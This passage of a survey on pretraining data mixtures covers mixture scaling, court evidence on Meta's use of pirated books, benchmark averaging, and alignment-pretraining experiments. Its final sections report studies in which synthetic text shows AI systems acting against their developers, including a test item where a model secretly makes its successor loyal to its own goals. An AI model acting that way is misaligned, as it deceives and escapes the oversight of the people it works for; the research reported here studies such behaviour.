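| By hand, from trials on the large model itself | 49.6% |
| On small models, ignoring size | 51.4% |
| With Shukor and colleagues' formula | 52.6% |
| With the new formula | 53.2% |

The new formula's mixture beat the one that ignored size on all seven tests, although the difference in programming was only 0.1 points. The mixture that ignored size still achieved half of the new formula's improvement over the hand-chosen mixture. Together with AutoScale's figures, this suggests that the best mixture changes with scale, and that a good mixture from a small experiment loses some of its advantage but usually remains useful. The midtraining result may not hold for the main stage of pretraining, where the model starts untrained.

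### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these tests stop at about one billion parameters, the largest size in DataDecide, Wang and colleagues' experiments and the Olmix comparison. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* tested its formula across model sizes only from 200 to 700 million parameters and from 122 million to one billion.

Two studies show that a mixture chosen on smaller models can work well on larger ones. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. On a broad set of benchmarks, the two trained on mixtures from their fixed-mixture formula scored 56 and 58, compared with 53 for equal shares and 52 for the natural distribution. *MergeMix* (2026) applied a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model to a 16-billion-parameter model, where it outperformed a manually tuned mixture. Both studies tested too few mixtures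 at the larger size to show how often choosing on smaller models would lead to the wrong mixture.

Leading models are much larger than those in these tests. Even Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, which is small compared with leading models, used about 1,500 times as much computation as the largest models in DataDecide and about 170 times as much as each of Shukor and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers who compared recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 thought data quality may matter less at such sizes, which would make the differences between datasets smaller and their ranking harder to predict.

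Olmo 3's billion-parameter test models used about 1,100 times as much computation as its 30-million-parameter proxies, and its 32-billion-parameter model used about 1,800 times as much as the test models. Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.896 covers only the step to one billion parameters. Checking the step to 32 billion directly would require at least one more full-size run on a different mixture.

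## Evidence from copyright disputes

Commercial laboratories seldom publish their data mixtures or the experiments behind them, but a lawsuit can force them to disclose some of this material. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries (websites that offer pirated books and articles) and using them to train its Llama models. Meta claimed fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, and the most important is usually the effect on the market for the original work. Both sides therefore had reason to gather evidence on what books contribute to a language model.

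### Meta's tests of pirated books

In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts about Meta's training data. About two thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl. The rest included Wikipedia, GitHub, books from Project Gutenberg and a pirated book collection called Books3. In October 2022, Meta also downloaded the shadow library Library Genesis (LibGen) to find out whether its contents were worth training on. If they were, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones.

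*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors suing Meta, quotes the company's internal documents. According to one, Meta would measure performance with different amounts of LibGen data and use the results to decide which licences to buy. According to another, December results from a test of LibGen's fiction showed a "negligible" benefit, while the legal limits on using the books were significant. Meta did not train a Llama model on that copy of the fiction.

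The quoted passage gives no scores, model size or number of runs, so the meaning of "negligible" is unclear. Llama 1, released two months later, was trained on Books3, which contains about 196,000 books. If the test mixture already included Books3, the experiment measured the gain from adding more books to a mixture that had many. A small gain would then be weak evidence of how much adding books would improve a mixture that had none.

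Meta's talks to license books for AI training failed, partly because publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company changed course and decided to train on LibGen. Mary Cronk Farrell's *Departing from History to Share a Very Personal Story* quotes a filing in which some at Meta call LibGen "essential to meet SOTA [state-of-the-art] numbers across all categories". This is a second-hand quotation of an opinion, but it suggests how strongly some staff had come to believe in the data's value.

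The two assessments could both be correct. The December assessment was about fiction, and LibGen also holds textbooks and research papers. A company trying to top the rankings may also regard a small gain as essential. The authors' lawyers wanted to show that Meta could have done without the pirated books, so they argued that the books had only made Llama "marginally better" relative to some competitors.

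Meta's later approach to licensing is easier to interpret because the company was, in effect, valuing each catalogue by the gain from adding it to the data it already had. According to the plaintiffs' reply, employees compared one publisher's catalogue with LibGen, found about 90% of it there already, and dropped the deal. By 2024 Meta had also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries, and planned to approach only the publishers with the most text still missing from its collection. A publisher whose books were widely pirated therefore had little new text to sell to Meta, however useful those books were to the model.

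### One book and all books

Meta also offered expert evidence that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Nick Vincent discusses this evidence in *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI* (2025), quoting a *Vanity Fair* report on the case.

Almost any single document would give that result. If the figure means 0.06 points and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 560 runs with the book and 560 without it. Failing to detect an effect in a practical number of runs therefore shows only that the effect is small compared with the noise.

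The figure also does not put a useful limit on what many books are worth together. If 200 books each added 0.06 points and did not overlap, they would add 12 points. Real books do overlap, so their separate gains cannot simply be summed, but a large gain from the whole collection is compatible with a tiny one from each book. For example, if two million books raised a score by five points, an equal share for each would be 0.0000025 points.

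Meta could therefore be right that one book is worth almost nothing, and its engineers could also have been right to want books, because removing one book may barely change a model's performance even if removing all of them lowers it. Longpre and colleagues measured the value of books as a class by removing them all from the Pile, and found that question-answering scores fell.

Vincent argues that no purely technical method can settle which group of creators to value. In a market or a lawsuit, the right group size depends on whether the creators can bargain together. The figure of 0.06% matters if every author negotiates alone. If everyone who had ever written training text bargained together, they could claim credit for the model's entire performance. Vincent considers both cases unrealistic and recommends estimating value for firms, groups of firms and economic sectors. Leave-one-out and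 Shapley values can both be calculated for such groups once the groups are defined.

Meta (2025) argued in its reply brief that no market existed for licensing the plaintiffs' books as training data and that none was likely to form. Chhabria found this hard to believe. He reasoned that even if one book was worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license many at once. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

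Other companies have already bought text in bulk. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) lists reported prices of about $10 million for more than 3,000 of Taylor & Francis's academic journals, $23 million for one-time access to Wiley's academic papers, and $60 million a year for Google's use of Reddit. These prices reflect the legal risk of copying without a licence and the cost of finding a substitute, as well as what buyers expect to gain, so they do not estimate a source's value in the way an ablation does.

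### Books in the June 2025 order

Chhabria accepted that books are "especially valuable training data". They are generally well written, and one of Meta's experts described them as "long but consistent", which helps a model learn to keep track of a long text. He also cited employees who called books the best resource they could think of and said it was really important to get more of them quickly. The order cites testimony and internal messages for these points, not benchmark scores. Short multiple-choice questions would also hardly measure the benefits it describes, such as handling long prompts and remembering what came earlier in a conversation.

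The authors' lawyers objected that Meta had given no evidence that training on a whole book was more useful than training on part of one. Chhabria answered that everyone agreed models improve with more high-quality text, so a whole book must help more than half of one. That is reasonable as a general rule, but it does not measure how much the second half adds, or how that compares with adding the same amount of text from another source.

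The value of books as training data did not decide the case. Chhabria held that lost licence fees did not count as harm, because authors have no legal right to the market for licensing their work for a use as transformative as training. He ruled for Meta on the training claim because these authors had presented too little evidence of any other harm, and stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. The Authors Guild (2025) objected to his decision not to count lost licence fees, because a market for such licences already existed.

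Chhabria thought the authors could have won by arguing that models trained on copyrighted books will flood the market with competing books. That argument depends on an ablation because, he wrote, the proper comparison is with a world in which models exist but have not been trained on copyrighted books. The authors would have had to show, among other things, that this training made Llama meaningfully better at producing competing books. Chhabria thought it likely had, citing evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write at length, but he found no hint of such a comparison in the authors' evidence.

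To test directly how copyrighted books affect the books a model produces, researchers would train two models with the same token budget, one on copyrighted books and the other on public-domain books or other lawful text in their place, and then compare the books the models produce. Measuring the effect of one book on a benchmark, or of LibGen on school mathematics, would not show this.

### An estimate from outside

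Researchers without access to a company's training data cannot run ablations on it, so Jia and Nagaraj looked for a natural experiment. They asked whether commercial models perform better on books in Books3 than on similar books outside it.

They assembled 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, and took up to 100 passages from each. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained exactly one name. They hid the name and asked six models to supply it, without identifying the book in the prompt. This test, called a name cloze, is very hard to pass without having seen the text, and people score about 0% on similar tasks.

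A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead, because a book that someone chose to pirate may also be widely quoted online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should not otherwise affect the score. Books3 is uneven in this respect, with almost 14% of its books dating from 2013 and 2014 alone. For each year *t* they calculated

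$$\text{Share}_t = \frac{\text{books in Books3 first published in year } t}{\text{all books in Books3}}$$

Without further controls, the estimated effect of inclusion is then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{accuracy},\ \text{Share}_t)}{\text{Cov}(\text{inclusion},\ \text{Share}_t)}$$

where inclusion is 1 for a book in Books3 and 0 for any other. Suppose that books from well-represented years are 50 percentage points more likely to be in Books3, and that a model's accuracy on them is 1.4 points higher. If inclusion is the only reason for the difference, its effect is 1.4 divided by 0.5, or 2.8 points. These are the actual estimates:

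| Model | Average accuracy | Effect of inclusion, in points | Effect relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | +1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | +0.1 | none detected |

Even the largest effect amounts to fewer than three more names per hundred passages. The estimates changed little when Jia and Nagaraj controlled for each book's popularity and ratings.

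The differences between models are hard to interpret. Jia and Nagaraj took the full text of every book from LibGen, including the comparison group of books that were not in Books3. Meta also trained on LibGen, so its Llama 3.1 models had probably been trained on many of the comparison books. That would shrink the measured effect of Books3 but keep average accuracy high, which is the pattern for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A small effect may therefore mean that a model was trained on more pirated books. Nor does a positive effect prove that a company used Books3, since another collection could also contain more books from the same years.

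The effect was larger for obscure books than for well-known ones. Jia and Nagaraj attribute this to redundancy, since a model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations but may have no source for an obscure one besides its full text. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which they call puzzling. Training on the full text of a book is unlikely to make a model worse at recalling it. A likelier explanation is that many of the most popular books are older classics, which are widely quoted but come from years with few books in Books3. If so, publication year affects accuracy in ways other than through inclusion in Books3, which violates the method's main assumption, at least for famous books.

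Jia and Nagaraj conclude that their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on a model's performance. Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), objects to the word "performance". Earlier researchers had used the same test to detect which books a model had memorised, and he sees no reason why recalling a name from a particular novel should make a model better at translating, summarising or reasoning. He argues that a better statistical design cannot help, because it would still estimate an effect on recall. He accepts that Books3 left a measurable trace in the models, but says the test reveals "almost nothing" about their general performance, and worries that courts and policymakers will read the headline figure of 21% to 23% without the caveats. His objection does not depend on his position in the wider dispute, in which Chhabria cites an article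 of his for a reading of fair use that favours developers.

Sag is right about the measure, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves describe the test as narrow. Their study estimates how much a book helps a model recall that same book, where its effect should be greatest. Meta's expert estimated how much a book improves performance on standard benchmarks, where the effect should be close to zero. The two findings are compatible, and neither measures how books as a class affect a model's writing.

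### What lawyers choose to disclose

Court records are good evidence of what a company tested, what its staff believed and what it was prepared to pay. Without them, outsiders would not know that Meta tested pirated fiction before licensing any, or that it ranked publishers by the text it was missing. The records are much weaker evidence of the size of an effect, because staff messages urging the purchase of more data are meant to persuade colleagues, and each side's experts answer the questions its lawyers ask.

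Each side also chose results that suited its legal argument. The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted the "negligible" result to show that Meta had copied millions of books without training Llama on that copy, and elsewhere in the same brief wrote that books had "proved highly valuable". Meta needed to show that the books were useful enough to justify copying them whole, but individually worth nothing. Neither side had a reason to publish a complete set of results, including unsuccessful tests, repeated runs and the composition of the baseline. The plaintiffs' reply mentions a 100-page digest of almost continuous tests on pirated data between March 2024 and February 2025. A few quoted sentences cannot show whether the results in the digest were typical, or whether Meta tested equally large amounts of lawful text as a substitute.

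Researchers can avoid this selection by training the models themselves. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) compare models trained with and without web pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, and call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. They remove all the text covered by a legal restriction at once, so the comparison estimates the combined value of the text that a change in the law would affect, which an experiment on one book cannot do.

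## What an average benchmark score conceals

Developers usually choose between mixtures by comparing average scores, but very different models can have the same average. Suppose one model scores 60 on question answering, 30 on code and 30 on mathematics. A second model, trained with more code and fewer web pages, scores 50, 40 and 30. Both average 40. The extra code has no value by that measure, although the code score rose by a third and the question answering score fell by a sixth.

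If test *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>* in the average, and including a source changes the score on that test by Δ<sub>*k*</sub>, the source's value is

$$\text{value} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

In the example, the source's value is 10 times the weight of code minus 10 times the weight of question answering. It is zero if the two weights are equal, positive if code counts for more, and negative if code counts for less. More training runs can't settle which value is right, because the weights depend on what the developer wants the model to do.

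### Where the weights come from

Counting each programming language as a separate task can change the weights in an average substantially. Olmix (Chen et al.) does this, and one set of programming problems supplies 17 of its 52 tasks, almost a third of the average, while HellaSwag makes up less than 2%. In total, 19 tasks are programming, seven are mathematics, and about half are question answering. With these weights, the first model in the example would lead by just over a point.

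A test on which mixtures differ by ten points also moves the average more than one on which they differ by one point. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens of web text, with and without FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational value. The filter raised the average over nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. About three quarters of that gain came from the two ARC sets of science questions, on which scores rose by 9.7 and 8.3 points. Scores fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points on HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

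The same team devised the 24 web topics that the Olmo developers later used, along with 24 formats such as tutorials and academic writing. They used RegMix to find the best proportions for MMLU and for HellaSwag, and the resulting mixtures differed greatly. The mixture for MMLU contained much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The mixture for HellaSwag favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials. A developer who used only one of these tests would get a confident ranking of topics that largely disagreed with the ranking from the other.

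Wettig and colleagues also examined what quality filters select. They sampled pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as the text that passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. Matching these proportions alone reproduced 84% of the filter's gain in average benchmark score. The same method reproduced only 35% of the gain from the filter behind DCLM. Much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's measure of quality is therefore a preference for topics and formats that suit the benchmarks.

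The loss on HellaSwag was avoidable. Combining the FineWeb-Edu filter with topic and format proportions chosen for both tests raised the HellaSwag score from 56.0% to 62.5% and left MMLU almost unchanged. A developer satisfied with the filter's higher average would have had no reason to look for this improvement.

### Predicting each task separately

Even a developer who cares only about the average can do better by predicting each test score separately. Chen and colleagues fitted their log-linear function at three levels of detail, then checked the predictions on 45 other mixtures. They also trained billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures.

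| What each function predicts | Correlation with actual scores | Final average, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.983 | 0.765 |
| The average for mathematics, code or question answering | 0.958 | 0.777 |
| The average of all tasks | 0.866 | 0.774 |

Separate functions fit better because an average of several exponential curves is generally not an exponential curve. In the earlier invented example, code steadily improved a programming test and steadily worsened a knowledge test, and the average was best at 23% code. A single exponential can only rise or fall as the share of code grows, so it cannot have its best point in the middle. If the developer fitted one to mixtures ranging from no code to all code, its best point would be at no code, and the developer might conclude that code was worthless.

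Fitting a separate function to each task has a drawback, because the score on one task is noisier than an average. But the developer then averages the predictions, so many of their errors cancel. With ordinary linear regression, this would give the same predictions as fitting one function to the average score, because the coefficients fitted to an average equal the average of the coefficients fitted to each task. The advantage of separate functions in Olmix therefore depends on their curvature.

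The final average improved by only 0.009 bits per byte, and the middle row is the earlier case in which a better fit did not carry over to larger models. But before anyone trains a large model on a proposed mixture, task-level functions can also identify the tests on which that mixture would probably worsen results.

### Perplexity over 546 domains

Average loss has the same problem. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) argued early and in detail against judging a model by a single perplexity figure. They assembled test text from 546 domains, including 100 Reddit communities, 100 programming languages and many academic fields. They trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different public corpus. All six used the same tokenizer, and the team removed training documents that contained passages from the test text.

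Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, and the other three added sources such as books, papers and code. The models trained only on Common Crawl did very badly on a few domains. The one trained on C4 had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, the arXiv papers in RedPajama. Guessing uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 50,000. The arXiv collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup scientists use for formulas, and C4's filters had probably removed nearly all such text.

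Whether a failure like this is visible depends on how the team combines the domains. If *D* domains are equally long and *L<sub>d</sub>* is the average loss per token on domain *d*, in natural-logarithm units, there are two obvious ways to combine them:

$$\text{ordinary perplexity} = e^{\frac{1}{D}\sum_d L_d} \qquad\qquad \text{macro average} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d e^{L_d}$$

If 545 domains have a perplexity of 16 and one more has a perplexity of 391,171, the ordinary perplexity is 16.3 and the macro average is 732. The one failed domain raises ordinary perplexity by only 0.3 but accounts for nearly all of the macro average. A source of LaTeX could therefore look worthless by ordinary perplexity even if it prevents a complete failure on one kind of text.

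Magnusson and colleagues warn that a close fit to a domain does not prove that a model has the skills of the people who write in it. They also compared the six models' perplexities with their scores on eight benchmarks, and perplexity on no single body of text predicted all eight well. Models with lower perplexity on C4 tended to score higher on HellaSwag (rank correlation −0.77), but those with lower perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, tended to score lower (0.83). Six models are too few to establish either relationship, especially since their ranking on a given benchmark changed considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

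### Patterns across 92 open models

Researchers can look for patterns in existing models instead of training new ones on many mixtures. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open pretrained models and their results on 12 benchmarks. The models had 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and most were released between 2019 and 2024. For each benchmark, they fitted decision trees to predict a model's score. Predictions based on size, token budget, architecture and data were more accurate on every benchmark than those based on size and token budget alone. The error fell by about 3% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and by 28% on Lambada, where models predict the last word of a passage.

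Many developers had not published their mixtures, so the team also estimated them from the models' output. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted the texts into categories such as web text, books and code. For models whose mixtures were known, the estimated and actual shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92.

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, which here divide a model's predicted score among its features, to find out which features mattered. A higher share of code was associated with better scores on HumanEval and worse scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Lambada. The best compromise seemed to be 15% to 25% code. Models whose output resembled web text also tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An average over all these tests would hide part of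 the relationship with code, since the gain on HumanEval offsets the losses on other tests.

These results are correlations, and the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of code from other differences between models. A model trained on a lot of code may also be newer, come from a different developer or have a different purpose. Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments, and they ran a few with models of 460 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. About 8% code was best for the language tests alone, and 15% to 25% was again a reasonable compromise. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, but a measure based on loss was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The experiments support the finding about code more clearly than the one about truthfulness.

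### Selecting data to match the tests

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tested what happens when developers optimise for benchmarks openly. Its method, called BETR, selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. Convert the questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their content, so that a program can measure how similar they are.
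2. Rank the sampled pages by similarity to each question, and give each page the best rank it receives from any question.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, apply it to the whole corpus and keep the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

The team used questions from the benchmarks' training sets and removed web text that overlapped with the test questions. They first targeted one benchmark at a time, using models of 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. These are some of the resulting scores, with the average over ten benchmarks in the last column:

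| Benchmark targeted | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model for HellaSwag scored only a few points above chance on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The models for ARC-Easy and TriviaQA are a real case like the example at the start of this section. Their averages differ by 0.6 points, but one answers nearly twice as many trivia questions correctly and the other scores 8 points higher on HellaSwag.

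Targeting all ten benchmarks avoids most of these losses within the ten, so the team looked at tests outside the set. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and scored them on the ten targeted benchmarks and on 39 others:

| Selection method | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
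| DCLM's quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Of the three methods, the one that ranked first on the ten benchmarks ranked last on the others, and the same happened with a second web corpus. The team considers this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The ten benchmarks cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, a range many developers would consider broad. The team argues that other selection methods optimise for similar benchmarks too, but more slowly, because researchers keep the filters that score well and discard the rest.

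The models in the second and third rows have almost identical scores in both columns, but BETR and the DCLM filter agreed on only 32% of the pages they ranked in the top tenth. The two versions of BETR agreed on 47% and produced models with different strengths. A developer could not tell from the averages which pages a model had learned from, or even whether two models had learned from similar pages.

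Adding benchmarks from the 39 to the targets made little difference up to about five, after which scores on the ten untargeted benchmarks rose steadily. The best share of text to keep also rose with the size of the training run, from about 3% at 10<sup>20</sup> operations to a predicted 30% at 10<sup>23</sup>, so the trade-off may be weaker in large models. The study used only English text and did not test whether the differences persist after post-training.

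### The case for averages

Averages remain useful, first of all because they reduce noise. If scores on each of *n* tests vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the variations on any two tests, the average varies by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each of ten tests has a *σ* of one point, their average has a *σ* of 0.32 points when the variations are independent and 0.53 when their correlation is 0.2. A source that improves every test by one point would therefore be hard to detect on any single test but much easier to detect in the average. Adding tests helps less when the variations are correlated, because a lucky run then raises many scores together.

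An average also helps a developer choose between mixtures. Only one mixture can go into the final run, and almost any change to it makes the model worse at something. The web topics chosen for Olmo 3 raised the average but lowered some test scores, so a team that rejected every mixture that lowered a score would have missed that improvement. Developers have to decide how much of one ability to trade for another, and a weighted average at least makes that decision explicit.

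Averages often track general ability as well. Liu and colleagues found that performance across their open models varied mainly in two ways, general language ability and coding, so an average of language tests captures much of what those tests have in common. Some tests were also related in the Apple study, where selecting pages for ARC-Easy helped with ARC-Challenge, MMLU and SciQ, another set of science questions.

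An average benchmark score is less informative for data ablations than for comparisons between finished models. Larger models trained on more text do better on most benchmarks, so an average distinguishes them well from smaller ones. An ablation keeps model size and token budget fixed, which removes the main reason for scores to rise together. The remaining differences are more likely to be trade-offs between benchmarks, which an average captures least well.

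### Behaviour outside the tests

A wider set of tests can correct the average only for the abilities they measure. The 52 tasks in Olmix cover mathematics, code and question answering. None of them measures whether a model is honest about what it does not know, refuses dangerous requests or tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), or how it describes itself. These behaviours have a weight of zero in the formula at the start of this section. If a source made a model more sycophantic but left its benchmark scores unchanged, the source's measured value would be zero, and a program searching for the best mixture would not limit the source's share beyond the usual penalty and repetition cap.

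A high average is also poor evidence that a model behaves well in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Selecting data to improve scores on ten benchmarks lowered scores on 39 others that also tested knowledge and reasoning, and honesty or refusal may have even less in common with those ten. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters make a model worse at recognising toxic text, an effect they could detect only because they tested for it.

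TruthfulQA comes closest to testing honesty among the benchmarks discussed here. But it mainly measures whether a model prefers a true answer to a popular misconception, which also depends on knowledge. A model could do well on it and still agree with a user's mistake. Liu and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover safety or societal bias.

Tests of these behaviours would be harder to add to the average than another exam. Many are designed for an assistant that follows instructions and holds a conversation, while a model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text. The developer would therefore have to post-train a model for each candidate mixture before testing it. The Olmo 3 team did a short version of this for its midtraining mixtures. Models of 30 million parameters are also probably too small to show most of these behaviours.

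## Experiments on specific behaviours

In a source ablation, researchers remove a source and check whether any scores change. To find out where a behaviour comes from, they start instead with a hypothesis, for instance that training on text about treacherous machines makes a model more willing to deceive people. They change only the text that the hypothesis concerns and measure the behaviour directly. Then they give every model the same post-training and measure again, because the public uses the finished assistant.

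If *B* is how often a model shows the behaviour, the experiment yields two effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{pretrained}} = B_{\text{altered}} - B_{\text{original}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{post-trained}} = B'_{\text{altered}} - B'_{\text{original}}$$

where *B*′ is the rate after post-training. The two effects can differ in size, and in one important case they had opposite signs.

### Text about AI

Pretraining corpora contain a great deal of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data:

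- The baseline had ordinary data.
- The filtered model had the same data without most of the text about AI. A keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeats of the remaining documents filled the gap.
- The misaligned-text model had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems act against the people they work for.
- The aligned-text model had ordinary data plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

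Training one such model took about 20,000 processor-hours and cost about $35,000.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users intend. In one question, the model is asked to design its own successor, and the misaligned option is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published writing on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour and as many showing bad behaviour, but they generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

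These are the percentages of misaligned choices. Post-training consisted of example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions, post-trained | Held-out questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
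| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also helped on the held-out questions. Post-training reduced the gap between the baseline and the aligned-text model from 36 points to 22 on the article questions. An instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" lowered the two models' rates to 34% and 9%.

The misaligned-text model made more misaligned choices than the baseline before post-training and fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They could not explain why this model became more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned examples.

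With the same instruction, the misaligned-text model's rate was 21%, so documents with the opposite message produced about half the improvement. This complicates the main result, because some of the benefit may come from familiarity with this kind of dilemma, whichever way the AI in the document chooses.

On seven capability benchmarks, the aligned-text model averaged 45%, against 49% for the baseline. Versions that received the aligned documents only late in training averaged 47%. The aligned-text model scored 11 points below the baseline on both ARC-Easy and PIQA but almost the same on some other tests. The pattern is erratic, since adding the same documents to the filtered data left the PIQA score unchanged but lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. The team lacked the resources to repeat runs, so part of the loss may be noise.

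### Guessing and test-shaped documents

Because every question has two options, a model that guesses will make misaligned choices half the time. The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The baseline had the strongest position bias, so its 45% may mean that it often failed to tell the options apart. The rise to 51% in the misaligned-text model is weak evidence for the same reason, especially as the held-out questions showed no rise. The rates of 9% and 6% are too far below 50% to be explained by guessing.

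The team also checked whether the test responds to real changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which earlier research had found can make a model malicious in general. The models then made substantially more misaligned choices, as expected. But the aligned-text model was as vulnerable to this training as the others, so its pretraining gave it no lasting protection.

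Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The models were not capable enough to be tested on such a task.

The held-out questions came from different texts, but the same model wrote them in the same format about the same sorts of risk, so they only partly address the objection that the team wrote its documents around the test. On broader personality tests, the pretrained models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

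In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added stories about good AI characters to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The stories improved the model's choices far less than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas did. The team accepts that this may be mainly because the documents resemble the test, although many of the stories' tokens also go to plot and scenery.

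Ordinary models can reach similar rates. With no added instruction, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 made misaligned choices on 15% of the article questions and its predecessor on 17%, compared with 13% for the aligned-text model. These models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the comparison suggests that aligned documents are not the only way to achieve a low rate.

### Timing and content

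In the main experiment, the synthetic documents appeared throughout training. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. These are the percentages of misaligned choices on the article questions:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Aligned text, pretrained | Aligned text, post-trained | Misaligned text, pretrained | Misaligned text, post-trained |
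|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| At the very end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

The content of the documents determined whether the pretrained model's choices got better or worse, and documents added late in training had a larger effect than those present throughout, with less than a tenth of the tokens. The models given misaligned documents late support the original hypothesis better than the main misaligned-text model does. They chose misaligned options well above the rate of guessing, and after post-training they were still about 10 points worse than the baseline. The reversal occurred only when misaligned examples were present throughout training.

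In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) isolated the effect of timing. They made six copies of a billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. Two copies trained on web pages, and the others on mathematics, educational text, discussion of norms, or safety text in which a critique follows an unsafe draft answer. After identical training on example conversations, the six models scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

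The models then went through a second stage of post-training, on pairs of better and worse answers, which made them refuse less often. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal each model lost in that stage, and how much less it lost than the web-text model:

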